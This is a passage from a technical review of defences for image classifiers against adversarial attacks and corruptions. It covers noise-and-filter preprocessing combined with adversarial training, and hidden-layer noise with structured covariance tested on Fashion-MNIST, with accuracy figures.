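Stalder and colleagues also added noise and filtering to a large network that already had adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, rose from 61.6% to 69.6%, or to 67.2% when the attacks averaged over the noise. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point. An attack designed to get around the filter reduced the improvement for Euclidean attacks and larger perturbations but did not eliminate it, so they suspect that the filter hides some gradients, particularly in those cases. In their tests under Gaussian noise, adversarial training and the combined preprocessing both performed well, while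 JPEG compression, one of the defences that had already failed the noise check in 2019, did much worse.

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) add the noise to a hidden layer instead of the image. They record how the activations in the second layer of a small network, trained on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, change when they alter the input. They then add Gaussian noise with the same covariance as those changes to that layer and retrain the later layers on clean images. For comparison, they use isotropic noise of equal total strength.

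| Test | No noise | Noise without structure | Noise with full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD attack, strength 0.16 | 0% | 4% | 33% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 4 of 5 | 59% | 62% | 82% |
| Motion blur, severity 4 of 5 | 30% | 29% | 64% |

Isotropic noise has little effect here because most of its strength is in directions that no attack or corruption uses. However, the rows come from more than one network. For each test, Preble and colleagues derived the noise covariance from the same kind of change they tested, and they used stronger noise for the attack than for the corruptions. Stronger noise protected better against AutoPGD but lowered accuracy on clean and blurred images, so no single setting was best for both.

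In a transfer experiment, they derived the covariance from images with Gaussian noise, then attacked the network with AutoPGD. At attack strength 0.04, accuracy was 69%, compared with 72% using a covariance derived from AutoPGD. At strength 0.18, the noise-derived covariance gave higher accuracy, 33% compared with 25%. Random noise and attacks thus seem to disturb this layer in similar directions, as expected if both push images across the same boundaries. Covariances from rotation, motion blur and most other corruptions gave little or no protection against attacks.

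Adversarial training protected better against PGD attacks than structured noise did. At attack strength 0.1, an adversarially trained network reached 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for the network with structured noise.
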